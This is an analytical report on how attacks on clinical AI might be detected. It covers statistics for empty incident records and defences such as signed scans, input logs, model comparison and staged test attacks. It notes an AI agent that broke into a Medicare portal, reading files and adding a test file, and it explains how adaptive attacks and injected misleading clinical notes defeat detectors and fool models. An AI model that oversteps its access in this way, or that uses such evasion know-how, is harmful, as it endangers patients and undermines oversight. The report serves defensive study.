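The table compares how people discovered the interference in each case, and how long it took.

| Case | What changed | Who discovered what, and how | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice Fusion | Advice shown to doctors | Prosecutors found the scheme during an inquiry into record software | About 3.5 years from launch to public announcement |
| Synnovis | Laboratory services were disrupted | The trust linked the attack to a death by reviewing the patient's care | 387 days from attack to public confirmation |
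| Medicare portal | An agent read files and added a test file | OpenAI found the break-in by reviewing its agents' past runs | Up to 54 days to discovery, 83 to notification |
| Pacemakers and pumps | Settings and doses, in demonstrations | Researchers found the flaws by testing devices | No confirmed malicious attack to measure |

Prosecutors who can demand a company's documents would have a good chance of exposing a manipulation that several people arranged. If a drug company paid a supplier to bias a model, for example, someone would have had to negotiate a price and describe what the buyer was getting. A lone intruder who altered X-rays would leave no contract and perhaps no emails. Prosecutors would also need a reason to open an inquiry, and in the Practice Fusion case that reason came indirectly from an unrelated death.

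Whistleblowers help under similar conditions. People who expose fraud against federal programmes can receive a reward under US law, as Delaney did. An employee who saw a colleague falsify training data would therefore have a strong financial reason to come forward if Medicare, the US government's insurance scheme, was paying for the product. But Delaney's suit achieved little until Foster came across it several years later. A whistleblower also has to know about the manipulation, and an outside attacker has no reason to tell anyone at the hospital.

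Many hospitals already review unexpected deaths, and these reviews could catch a manipulated model that caused sudden harm, such as one that recommended too much insulin. They are much less suited to catching missed tumours, because a patient who dies of cancer two years after a false all-clear has not died unexpectedly.

A supplier that kept every image its clinical AI received and every answer it gave could search those records for past attacks. OpenAI could find the Medicare break-in because it had records of what its own agents had done, although an altered image would be harder to recognise than an agent breaking into a server. An attacker might also leave a record with an AI company if he used its commercial service, but not if he ran a model on his own computer.

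Security testing is a poor way to discover past attacks. Radcliffe proved that an attacker could take over his pump, but he could not tell from this whether anyone had done it to another patient.

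## What can an empty record tell us about the number of attacks?

An empty record is evidence against attacks only to the extent that an attack would probably have been recorded. If most successful attacks on clinical AI would become public, the lack of a confirmed case means there have been few, but if almost none would, an empty record is about as likely after a hundred attacks as after one.

### When silence is informative

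People often infer from a lack of news that something hasn't happened, and they are often right. An essay in the Illinois Times describes a sports fan who worries that his team will trade its star player. If he hears nothing, he can take that as a sign that it hasn't, because reporters would cover the trade at once. The essay also describes a friend of the writer who denied that extreme world poverty had fallen, on the grounds that he would have heard about it. But the fall had received little coverage, so he would probably have heard nothing either way.

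Absence of evidence is evidence of absence, despite the popular saying to the contrary, and a passage by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted on Econlib, explains why. Suppose that finding a confirmed attack would make a researcher more confident that attacks are common. Her confidence before she searches is a weighted average of what it would be if she found a case and what it would be if she didn't, so finding nothing must lower it. The drop may be large or tiny, depending on how likely she was to find a case if attacks were common.

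The philosopher Elliott Sober discusses the saying using fossils as his main example (Sober (2009), in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*). If two species share an ancestor, intermediate forms must once have lived, so failing to find their fossils is evidence against the shared ancestor. It is only weak evidence, because few animals turn into fossils and people dig up few of those, so the gap would be likely even if the ancestor had existed.

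Drug trials can present the same problem. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) describe a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had shown that it needed 1,800. If one treatment had been better by the amount that mattered, the trial had only a 5% chance of a statistically significant result. At the usual significance threshold, the chance would have been about the same if the treatments were equally good. The negative result was therefore almost worthless as evidence that the treatments were equally effective, yet the researchers concluded that they were.

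Altman and Bland advise people who are told there is "no evidence" for something to ask first whether there is any information at all. For clinical AI, that means asking how likely an attack is to be recorded (*q*).

### The zero-count formula

Under the "rule of three", which Hanley and Lippman-Hand proposed in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983), if none of *n* patients has a complication, a doctor can be 95% confident that its risk is at most 3/*n*. If the risk is *p*, the chance that none of the *n* patients has the complication is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

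Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to use the rule and applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of damage to a major blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

The surgeons knew how many operations they had done, but nobody has a list of attacks on clinical AI, so the formula needs a different form. Let *N* be the expected number of successful attacks in some period, and let *q* be the chance that each one reaches the record. *N* is an average, so a period with an *N* of 2 might contain no successful attacks or five.

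If exactly *k* attacks succeed, the chance that all of them stay off the record is (1 − *q*)^*k*. If attacks occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly *k* is e^(−*N*) *N*^*k*/*k*!. Multiplying these two chances and adding up the results for every possible *k* gives

P(no record) = Σ [e^(−*N*) *N*^*k*/*k*!] (1 − *q*)^*k* = e^(−*N*) e^(*N*(1 − *q*)) = e^(−*Nq*)

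The chance of an empty record depends only on *Nq*, the expected number of attacks on the record. That chance is 37% when *Nq* is 1 and 5% when *Nq* is 3. If *N* were above about 3/*q*, the record would be empty less than 5% of the time, so 3/*q* is the 95% upper bound on *N*.

*A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2018) applies the same basic model to tuberculosis in Brazil, where official figures miss some patients. It also points out the model's main weakness, which is that many badly reported events can produce the same count as a few well reported ones.

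### Two invented values of *q*

The table shows two invented cases, one in which most attacks are lost at some step before they are recorded and one in which most are recorded.

| | Weak chain | Strong chain |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the wrong output | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Someone recognises that it was deliberate | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Someone reports it | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Someone publishes the report | 0.5 | 0.9 |
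| Recording probability, *q* | 0.006 | 0.52 |
| 95% upper bound on *N* | About 500 | About 6 |
| Chance of an empty record if *N* is 1 | 99.4% | 60% |
| Chance of an empty record if *N* is 100 | 55% | Practically zero |

Each step in the weak chain works some of the time, but together they leave 994 of every 1,000 attacks unrecorded. If just one step improved, so that staff noticed 80% of wrong outputs instead of 20%, *q* would rise to 0.024 and the bound would fall to about 125.

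The last two rows show how well an empty record distinguishes a small problem from a large one. With the weak chain, an empty record is 99.4/55, or about 1.8, times as likely if *N* is 1 as if it is 100. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should raise the probability of *N* = 1 only from 50% to 64%, even though the two numbers differ a hundredfold. With the strong chain, the ratio is about 2 × 10^22, which practically rules out 100 attacks.

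In *Comparative assessment of passive surveillance in disease-free and endemic situation*, Hadorn, Seric Haracic and Stärk (2008) estimated a real chain of this kind for *Brucella melitensis*, a bacterium that makes sheep and goats miscarry. They asked how likely Switzerland would be to find it through ordinary reporting if it returned. The farmer has to call a vet (probability 0.2), the vet has to take a sample (0.5), and the test has to work (0.95). For a large infected flock, this gives a chance of detection of about 0.095.

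The researchers assumed that a single miscarriage would not prompt a farmer to call, so the chance of detection was zero in flocks of fewer than 20 animals, which make up about 81% of Swiss flocks. Their median result implies that an infected flock had about a 0.7% chance of detection, averaged over all flock sizes, which is close to the weak chain's 0.6%. The Swiss figures for the farmer and the vet are rough because they came from Hadorn's personal experience, but they show that a *q* below 1% can arise in a country with trained vets, a good test and a legal duty to report.

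### What the record adds to other evidence

The bound of 500 is the highest number of attacks that an empty record leaves reasonably plausible if one knows nothing else, not an estimate of how many have happened. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that people usually have other information and should use it.

They return to an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand in which none of 167 patients reacts badly to a new contrast agent, a substance that makes parts of the body show up on scans. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the risk is 1.8%. But suppose the old agent caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, and doctors expected the new one to be similar. With one reasonable version of that expectation, the upper limit falls to 0.11%.

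The same approach works for attacks. Suppose someone expects about ten successful attacks of a certain kind, perhaps because few people have a motive, and considers larger numbers steadily less likely. (Her prior for *N* is an exponential distribution with a mean of 10.) An empty record would lower her estimate from 10 to 1.6 with the strong chain, but only to 9.4 with the weak one. If *q* is as low as in the weak chain, anyone who believes that attacks are rare is relying almost entirely on the argument about motives, which may still be right.

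Priors meant to assume nothing still give different upper limits. Treating every value of *N* as equally plausible at the start again gives a limit of about 500 with the weak chain. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to small numbers and produces a limit of about 320. Winkler and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement in the contrast example and concluded that such priors are not really neutral when the count is zero.

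### Where the model is too simple

The first problem is that *q* differs between types of attack. Suppose half the attacks of one type would reach the record, but only one in a thousand of another type would. The empty record then puts an upper limit of about 6 on the number of attacks of the first type and about 3,000 on the second. If attacks of some type have no chance of reaching the record, like the disease in the small Swiss flocks, the record sets no limit on their number.

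Adding these limits together would be a mistake. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three figures makes the result more pessimistic than the intended 5%. If three types of attack each have a *q* of 0.006, the limit is about 500 for each type and also about 500 for all three together, because the expected number of recorded attacks across the whole group has to stay below 3.

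A second problem is that the steps in the chain affect one another. Multiplying their probabilities is correct if each is conditional, meaning the chance that an attack passes that step given that it passed all the earlier ones. Models of animal disease surveillance, such as those in *Vaccination of poultry against highly pathogenic avian influenza*, define their steps this way. But taking the chance of noticing an error from one survey and the chance of reporting it from another would mean multiplying averages, and the result could be badly wrong.

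For example, suppose that half of all attacks hit attentive hospitals, where the four steps have chances of 0.35, 0.35, 0.5 and 0.8. The other half hit inattentive ones, where the chances are 0.05, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Each step's average chance is the same as in the weak chain. But about 4.9% of attacks on attentive hospitals reach the record, and almost none of the others do, so the overall *q* is about 0.025, four times the weak chain's figure. The bound falls from 500 to about 120.

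Dependence can also make the true *q* lower than the product of the averages, as it would if the hospitals that are best at recognising attacks were the ones with the most cautious lawyers.

A third problem is that one attack may affect many hospitals. Suppose someone poisons a model that 40 hospitals use, and each hospital independently has a 0.6% chance of recording the attack. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.994^40, or about 21%. Hadorn and colleagues use the same formula to combine flocks. The limit is then about 14 such attacks, but they would reach 560 hospitals.

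But the 40 hospitals are probably not independent. If the supplier tells all of them that the errors are drift, most will probably believe it. In the extreme case, they all succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 0.6%, and the limit returns to 500 attacks.

Finally, attacks may come in bursts. If one criminal group finds a method that works, others may copy it, and if nobody finds one, there may be no attacks for years. Statisticians often use a negative binomial distribution for counts that vary this much, and Stoner and colleagues allow for it in their model. With a fairly strong tendency to cluster (a dispersion parameter of 1), the chance of an empty record becomes 1/(1 + *Nq*) and the bound rises from 3/*q* to 19/*q*. This is over 3,000 attacks for the weak chain and about 37 for the strong one. The figure of 3 therefore depends on attacks being independent, which may not hold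 if criminals learn from each other.

These problems make the bound imprecise, but they do not change the main result. If an attack is unlikely to be recorded, an empty record is consistent with a wide range of attack numbers.

### What one confirmed case would change

Suppose a regulator confirmed one attack tomorrow. The chance of exactly one recorded attack is *Nq* e^(−*Nq*), so the evidence would shift by a factor of 100 towards an *N* of 100 over an *N* of 1. With the weak chain, it would go from favouring 1 by 1.8 to 1 to favouring 100 by about 55 to 1. The best-fitting *N* would be 1/*q*, or about 167.

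One confirmed case would change the lower bound on *N* the most. An empty record is always compatible with no attacks, but with one confirmed case and the weak chain, the 95% lower bound would be about 9. The upper bound would change much less, from about 500 to about 790.

With the strong chain, one case would be much less alarming. The best estimate would be about two attacks, and 100 would still be practically impossible. A single case could therefore indicate a large hidden problem or an isolated crime, depending on how likely such an attack was to become public.

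A confirmed case might also raise *q* for later attacks. Hadorn and colleagues assumed that Swiss farmers would rarely suspect brucellosis, since the country's last case was in 1985. They put the chance that a farmer would call the vet at 0.2 in Switzerland and 0.5 in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where the disease was common. Hospital staff may likewise not suspect an attack because they have never heard of a confirmed one, which would help keep the record empty. If a first case prompted hospitals to look harder, several more might soon be found even if the number of attacks had not increased.

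### Could the first case be a false alarm?

The first confirmed case might also be a mistake. Winkler and colleagues became interested in zero counts when Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 babies had tested negative in the same screening programme. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) calculates the chance that she had the disorder, assuming it affects one baby in 250,000. If the test never gave a false positive, she certainly had it. If it gave one for every 13,000 healthy babies, the chance was only 4.9%.

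Reports of attacks raise the same difficulty. Suppose *N* is 10 and the weak chain applies, so the expected number of genuine attacks on record is 0.06. If the expected number of mistaken reports is also 0.06, for instance because an investigator might mistake a faulty update for sabotage, the first recorded case would be as likely to be false as true.

Studies of animal disease often assume that no false positives remain. *Combining information from surveys of several species*, which estimates whether Nordic countries are free of a tapeworm, assumes that follow-up tests remove them all. For clinical AI, counting only confirmed attacks also excludes false reports, though less reliably. It also excludes true reports that nobody confirms, which would include the claimed attack on the NHS trust if it really happened.

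The possibility of false reports does not change what we can infer from an empty record about the number of real attacks, *N*. It makes an empty record less likely by the same proportion for every value of *N*, so it cancels out when we compare one value with another.

### Why an empty record does not mean that clinical AI is safe

The lack of confirmed cases would not prove that clinical AI is safe, even if the record were complete. The number of successful attacks depends on how many people try and how often they succeed, so a system that anyone could fool would have no successful attacks on record if nobody had tried. Experiments are better evidence of how easy a system is to fool, and attacks often succeed in them. Drug companies, criminals or patients could also acquire new reasons to attack, so a clean record up to 2026 is weak evidence that attacks will stay rare.

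An incomplete record supports an even weaker conclusion. If *q* is 0.006, an empty record is consistent with hundreds of attacks. If there were 500 attacks and each hid tumours in five patients, 2,500 patients would have received a false all-clear. Eypasch and colleagues similarly called it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend an operation based on a single small series without complications.

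Clinical AI could still be safe for the average patient. Even 2,500 missed tumours would be a small share of the scans that hospitals perform, and software that finds enough additional tumours could save lives on balance. Showing that it does would require evidence of the software's benefits, which a lack of reported attacks doesn't provide.

### Why it does not mean that attacks are widespread but hidden

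An empty record on its own can never support the opposite conclusion, that attacks are common and well concealed. For any *q* above zero, the probability of an empty record, e^(−*Nq*), falls as *N* rises, so finding nothing always favours fewer attacks, if only slightly. If *q* is zero, the empty record doesn't favour either conclusion. A claim that attacks are widespread therefore needs other evidence, such as altered files or money that changed hands.

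This belief is also hard to test while *q* is unknown, because its holder can adjust *q* to fit any search result. Suppose someone claims there have been 10,000 successful attacks. For the empty record to have even a 5% chance, *q* would have to be no more than about 0.0003, or three recorded attacks in every 10,000. She can simply say that *q* is that low. If another search finds nothing, she can lower *q* further and take the result as proof that the attackers are even better hidden than she thought.

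Measuring *q* would settle this. If researchers showed that at least 1% of attacks like these reach the record, 10,000 attacks would produce about 100 recorded cases or more, and the empty record would make the claim untenable. An exact figure isn't necessary, because a reliable minimum for *q* is enough to set an upper limit on *N*. Conversely, if researchers showed that at most 0.001% of attacks reach the record, its emptiness would be almost no reason to dismiss the claim, because 10,000 attacks would still leave it empty at least 90% of the time.

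According to Stoner and colleagues, separate studies estimated that Brazil detected between 84% and 91% of its tuberculosis cases from 2012 to 2014, which lets researchers correct the official count. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) likewise found that its method could recover true numbers if it had enough outside information, such as a national reporting rate. Nobody has published an equivalent detection rate for attacks on clinical AI.

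For now, hospitals have to decide on precautions without knowing how many attacks there have been. Altman and Bland wrote in 1995 that a lack of evidence may not justify inaction when public health is at stake. Their examples included a suggested link between cot mattresses and sudden infant deaths, and the possible spread of BSE, or mad cow disease, from cows to people. At the time, people could say there was no clear evidence for either. In 1996, the British government announced that BSE had probably caused a fatal brain disease in people. In 1998, an expert inquiry found nothing to support the mattress theory.

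## How could hidden attacks be made visible?

Hospitals could expose some hidden attacks with fairly simple record-keeping. Digitally signed images and saved inputs would reveal, and help prove, that someone had altered a scan on its way to the AI. They would be much less useful for detecting a poisoned model. Researchers have proposed automated detectors, but these would raise far more false alarms than true ones, and an attacker who knows how they work can often evade them.

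### Signed images

A digital signature shows whether a file has changed since someone signed it. Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, recommend that hospitals sign scans. The scanner computes a hash, a short code that changes if even one pixel does. It encrypts the hash with a private key that no other machine has and attaches the resulting signature to the image. The AI system decrypts the signature with a matching public key, computes the hash again from the image it received, and compares the two hashes. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, already has a field for signatures, and some scanners can create them.

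In the claimed attack on the NHS trust, this signature check would have flagged the first altered X-ray, before the vendor noticed odd scores in the fourth week. It also works against attackers who know about it, because the ability to fool a model does not help them forge a signature.

Signatures can't reveal anything done before the scanner signs the image. Charmoli's X-rays of drilled teeth would have carried valid signatures, and so would a photograph taken through a lens with an adversarial patch on it. Signatures also don't protect against a poisoned model, which would misread a correctly signed scan. The AI system also has to reject unsigned images, or an intruder could delete the signature, but this is a problem for hospitals with old scanners that may not be able to sign images.

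The main practical objection to signing images is that hospital software often changes them for good reasons, such as compressing them or removing the patient's name. Each change breaks the signature, so the software would have to check the old signature and add its own. Every program that signs images would then hold a key that attackers would want to steal. In the NHS account, the intruder had taken over the transfer software's login. If that software had been able to sign images, the intruder might have been able to sign the altered ones.

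### Logs of what the model received

An investigator needs a log of each input exactly as the model received it, with the model's answer, the time and the version number, because a failed signature check does not show how an image changed or what the model did with it.

A log makes it much easier to investigate a suspected attack later, though it doesn't raise an alarm by itself. If a tumour turns up a year after an all-clear, someone can check within minutes whether the saved input differs from the archived original. For a language model, the log should include the operator's instructions and every document the model looked up, so that it preserves a hidden sentence even if someone later replaces the letter that contained it.

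Version numbers help reveal poisoning. A hospital that suspects an update can run last year's scans through the old and new versions and see which patients' scores changed. This fails if the poisoning happened before the hospital bought the model, because the hospital then has no clean version to compare with the new one.

At roughly 20 megabytes each, 10,000 X-rays take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. CT scans need more space. A hospital could save space by logging a hash of every input and keeping a full copy only when the hash does not match the archived image, provided it can exactly repeat any resizing done before the image reached the model.

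Privacy is a more serious objection. A log is another store of patient data that could leak, and it has to be kept for years to help investigate missed cancers. HiddenLayer describes a flaw in a scribe that exposed two weeks of consultations. An intruder could also edit the log to hide an attack, so it should be kept on a separate system that allows new entries but no changes to old ones.

### Comparing several models

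A hospital could also give the same case to several models and look for disagreements. *Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY A Multi-Model Approach Harnessing Bias in Medical AI* (Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane, 2025) demonstrated this with more than 30 language models and 12 invented cases. MEDLEY was designed to show doctors minority opinions and biases that a single answer would hide, not to find attacks. They describe it as "not yet a validated clinical tool".

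*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, which Abtahi also co-wrote, proposes using MEDLEY to detect poisoning. A hospital would run its current model alongside two earlier versions and models from other suppliers, record how often they normally disagree, and then watch for changes, such as a sudden rise in disagreements about one group of patients. If one supplier's model starts to disagree with the rest, someone may have poisoned it. If all the current models agree with each other but not with the older versions, medical practice has probably changed.

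The paper labels all these arrangements unvalidated. It leaves open how much computing they would need, how many alerts they would produce, and how many of those would be false. Normal disagreement could be large, because agreement in the original demonstration ranged from 48% on a dementia case to 95% on two others.

The proposal makes most sense for poisoning that affects only one supplier. If models from different suppliers share a public dataset or were built from the same earlier model, they could all learn the same error and agree on it.

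Comparing models' outputs is also weaker against attacks on the input, because every model receives the same altered image or letter. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) tested systems in which several AI agents discuss a case before deciding. In one system, most of the agents agreed on a wrong answer in about one record in five. Inserting a misleading passage raised this to almost two-thirds, and the wrong answer was nearly always the attacker's. All the agents in that system ran on the same underlying model, so models from different suppliers might have disagreed more.

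### Testing the detectors

A detector can look for signs of manipulation in the input instead of comparing models. In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) claim up to 99.8% accuracy for a detector that adds a little random noise to an image and measures how far the model's answer moves. Noise tends to disrupt an attack's carefully calculated pixel changes and push the answer back towards the correct one, while the answer for a genuine image should hardly move. The detector repeats this eight times, takes the median, and flags the image if the shift is unusually large.

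The 99.8% figure is the best of 36 results and comes from one type of attack on one model that read brain scans. On average, the detector caught 94.8% of altered images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of genuine ones. These figures leave out attacks that failed to change the model's answer and images the model had misread to begin with. In the one test that included both, the detector caught 86.1%. A hospital would still want to know about failed attacks, even though missing one harms no patient.

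The simulated attacker also stopped as soon as the model's answer flipped. This left the image close to the border between "healthy" and "diseased", where noise can most easily flip the answer back. A real attacker could keep altering the image to move it further from that border.

More importantly, the researchers did not test an attacker who knew about the detector. They write that evading their method is as hard as making an attack that survives noise, and their conclusion refers to "the inability to craft an adaptive attack". Earlier work suggests that such attacks are possible. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) studied defences that use noise to clean images. An attacker who assumed the defender would add noise, and made a single adjustment for it, left the randomised defences with an accuracy of 23.8% at best. With unlimited adjustments,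 accuracy fell to zero. The study did not concern medical images, but an alteration that survives noise would get past the new detector. *When Background Matters* also found that its attack on medical models held up well against added noise.

Levy and colleagues had already shown that medical defences can fail badly in this situation. They rebuilt five published defences and attacked each one twice, first with the method its designers had used and then with one adapted to the defence. The table gives one result for each.

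| Defence | Accuracy with no attack | Original attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags unusual activity inside the model | 95.2% | 90.4% | 4% |
| Averages the answers of several models | 84.7% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Removes noise from the image | 85.5% | 43.2% | 3% |
| Flags unusual activity and trains on attacked images | 79.5% | 45.4% | 19.4% |
| Adds protective layers to the model | 84.6% | 50% | 22.9% |

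To beat the first defence, they calculated pixel changes that fooled both the model and the detector. To beat the second, they calculated a separate change for each model and applied the average, which fooled all the models. This suggests that comparing models may not reveal altered images, because models that all make the same mistake do not disagree.

Most of these attacks assumed full knowledge of the defence, and the researchers had to substitute a different network in two of the five cases. But they beat the noise-removing defence using only models they had built themselves. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of defences for language models that look up documents, describes the same pattern outside medicine, where attackers who adapted their methods broke ten detection methods in one study and thirteen defences in another. Some newer studies, such as *GraphRectify* (2026), include attacks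 aimed at their own detectors.

Anyone who can calculate invisible pixel changes can probably also evade a detector whose design is public, though the detector could still catch a careless attacker.

### Newer tests on X-rays and clinical text

The closest recent independent test covers detectors of wholly synthetic X-rays rather than of small pixel changes. In *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026) set a detector to a 5% false-alarm rate on genuine images. It wrongly flagged 110 of 2,297 new genuine images from the same collection (4.8%) and caught 4,677 of 5,000 fakes (93.5%) from a generator that was not used in its training. On genuine X-rays from a different collection, it wrongly flagged 568 of 957 (59.4%).

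Shahriyar and colleagues tested an existing detector, MedForge-Reasoner, which labeled 178 of 300 genuine X-rays as fake. In *MedForge* (2026), its developers had reported accuracy above 89% on four unfamiliar datasets. The two tests are not fully comparable, partly because MedForge-Reasoner was designed mainly to find local tampering, but a hospital should test a detector on its own images before trusting it. Shahriyar and colleagues conclude that an image's pixels cannot prove that it came from a real examination, and they argue for separate records of its origin.

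Many detectors of prompt injection look for commands to the model, so they can miss an attack written as a false clinical opinion. Sakib and colleagues tested a note that attributed the wrong answer to a team of specialists. Even with the best existing defence, the note succeeded in 31% of cases on one model and 44% on another.

One defence separates the patient's symptoms and test results from other people's judgments, then asks a model whether the findings support each judgment. It cut the success rate of the attacks on medical exam questions to between 4% and 7%. Attackers who adapted to it still succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases, compared with 54% to 84% without the defence. A log of the judgments it rejects could help an investigator find a doctored letter, although honest doctors also write opinions that the record does not support.

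### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose one image in 100,000 has been altered, and a detector catches 95% of altered images and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. A hospital group that checks a million images has 10 altered ones and 999,990 genuine ones.

True alarms = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

False alarms = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alarm in 1,050 would be real. If each took five minutes to check, staff would spend more than 800 hours finding 9 or 10 altered images. At the 3.0% false-alarm rate that Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska report, there would be about 30,000 false alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one genuine image in 105,000.

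A hospital that can automatically check a detector's alarms by comparing flagged images with their archived originals could check every image this way and would not need the detector. Detectors are therefore more useful where no trusted original exists, as with photographs that patients send in.

Counting alarms may work better than investigating each one. If a hospital group reads 10,000 scans in six weeks, it should expect about 100 false alarms, give or take 10. An attack on 350 scans, about the size of the claimed NHS attack, would raise the total to about 430. An attack on five scans would add about five alarms, too few to stand out from the usual variation. A new scanner could also cause a large jump, as the change of collection did in the test by Shahriyar and colleagues, so a jump would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove an attack.

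### Test attacks that staff do not expect

None of these measures shows how often a hospital would notice an attack. The most direct way to find out is to have an authorised team carry out harmless attacks without telling staff when. Many organisations already send employees fake phishing emails for the same reason.

Suppose the team stages 10 separate attacks and nobody notices any of them. The zero-count reasoning still applies, but the number of attempts is now known. If each attack had the same independent chance *d* of being noticed, solving (1 − *d*)^10 = 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of about 26% on the detection rate. With 100 unnoticed attacks, the bound would be about 3%. If staff noticed three of 10 attacks, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

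The team has to decide in advance what counts as noticing. If the software reports a clear scan and a radiologist reports the tumour anyway, she has caught the error, but the attack passes the first step of the recording chain only if she or someone else records that the software was wrong. The team can then see whether anyone asks why, keeps the files and tells the security staff.

Testing a copy of a clinical model, as the AI agents in Eniolade's experiment did, measures how easily the model fails but not whether anyone in a hospital would notice. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities* also recommends exercises in which a security team simulates an attack, mainly to train staff.

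Patients would need strong safeguards:

- The team should use invented patients, with scans from people who have agreed to this, so that nobody's treatment depends on a false result.
- A senior clinician who knows about the test should be on call to stop it, and no result should be able to trigger an appointment or a prescription.
- Invented patients should not go ahead of real ones in the queue, and tests should stop when a department is under pressure.
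- Afterwards, the team should remove the invented records from the hospital's files, statistics and training data.

An ethics committee and the supplier should approve the plan. Even then, radiologists would spend time on patients who do not exist, and some would resent the deception. Announcing that tests will take place sometime during the year would be fairer to staff, but might make them more alert than usual and so inflate the detection rate. Managers should not use the results to discipline anyone, because staff would otherwise learn to hide what they missed.

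These tests cannot measure slow detection, such as finding a tumour two years after a false all-clear. Their results also apply only to the kinds of attack that the team tries.

### Forensic review of unexplained errors

Once someone notices an error, a forensic review can show whether a person caused it. The reviewer would compare the input with the original, run the original through the same version of the model, check which accounts handled the file, and search any text for hidden instructions.

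This works even when an attack is too small to show up in the statistics. In the earlier example, a hospital's software misses 25 cases in a year, five of them because of an attacker, and the total looks like bad luck. But if the attacker altered the images in transit and the hospital logs its inputs, a review of all 25 would find all five. Reviewing five chosen at random would give a 71% chance of finding at least one of the attacked cases. The hospital must first learn about the missed cases, which may take years.

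A review would miss most poisoning, because the original image would produce the same wrong answer. To investigate further, the hospital would need help, and perhaps training data, from the supplier. Before installing an update, the hospital should at least ask the supplier to keep a copy of the old model.

At an hour per case, 25 reviews a year would take about three working days, and keeping the logs would add some cost. Keeping the reviews going may be harder, since most would find an ordinary error and a manager looking for savings could reasonably ask what they had achieved. A regional team that serves many hospitals would find more attacks and develop more skill.

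### Reporting suspicions safely

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities* calls on regulators to create ways to report suspected manipulation of medical AI. The simplest way is to add a category to existing forms. This category should cover suspected as well as proven attacks, and include attacks that involve no break-in, such as a doctored letter, which current codes do not seem to describe. The form could also have fields for the model's version and whether the hospital has kept the input.

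Adding a category for suspected attacks would take little work, and it would let an analyst find these reports without reading thousands of descriptions. It would not help when nobody suspects an attack, and the first well-publicised case could prompt many mistaken reports that unfairly damage a supplier. Regulators could reduce that risk by publishing the number of suspected cases immediately but naming products only after an investigation.

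People also need a way to report problems without risking their careers. In the United States, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA can avoid some penalties. A similar system for clinical AI could protect a radiologist who relied on a false all-clear, a supplier's employee who saw a colleague falsify training data, and a security researcher who tested a product in good faith.

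Protecting those who report attacks could let a careless hospital or supplier escape responsibility, so the protection should cover the act of reporting and not the conduct that harmed the patient. Confidentiality could also keep an attack off the public record indefinitely. A fixed deadline for publishing an anonymised account, set to give the supplier time to fix the flaw first, would largely prevent this, although people might still recognise the hospital. Patients who may have been harmed should be told directly, before the account is published.

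### Sharing evidence between hospitals

Sharing the details of a single proven attack may be more useful than pooling hospitals' counts of missed cases. If one hospital finds a pattern that someone added to its X-rays, or a hidden sentence in a letter, it can send that to other hospitals. Those that have logged their inputs can then search for the same thing without exchanging any patient records. This takes little work once the logs exist, but a leaked pattern could help a copycat, so hospitals might at first share it only through a trusted group.

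The European Health Data Space, which will connect health data for about 450 million people in 27 countries, could support wider comparisons. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities* suggests checking where models from different countries disagree, and urges the European Commission to include security requirements in the rules it must adopt by March 2027. It also warns that the network would give attackers 27 national bodies to target, some with weaker security than others. Models that countries train together through the network could spread poisoned data from one country to the rest.
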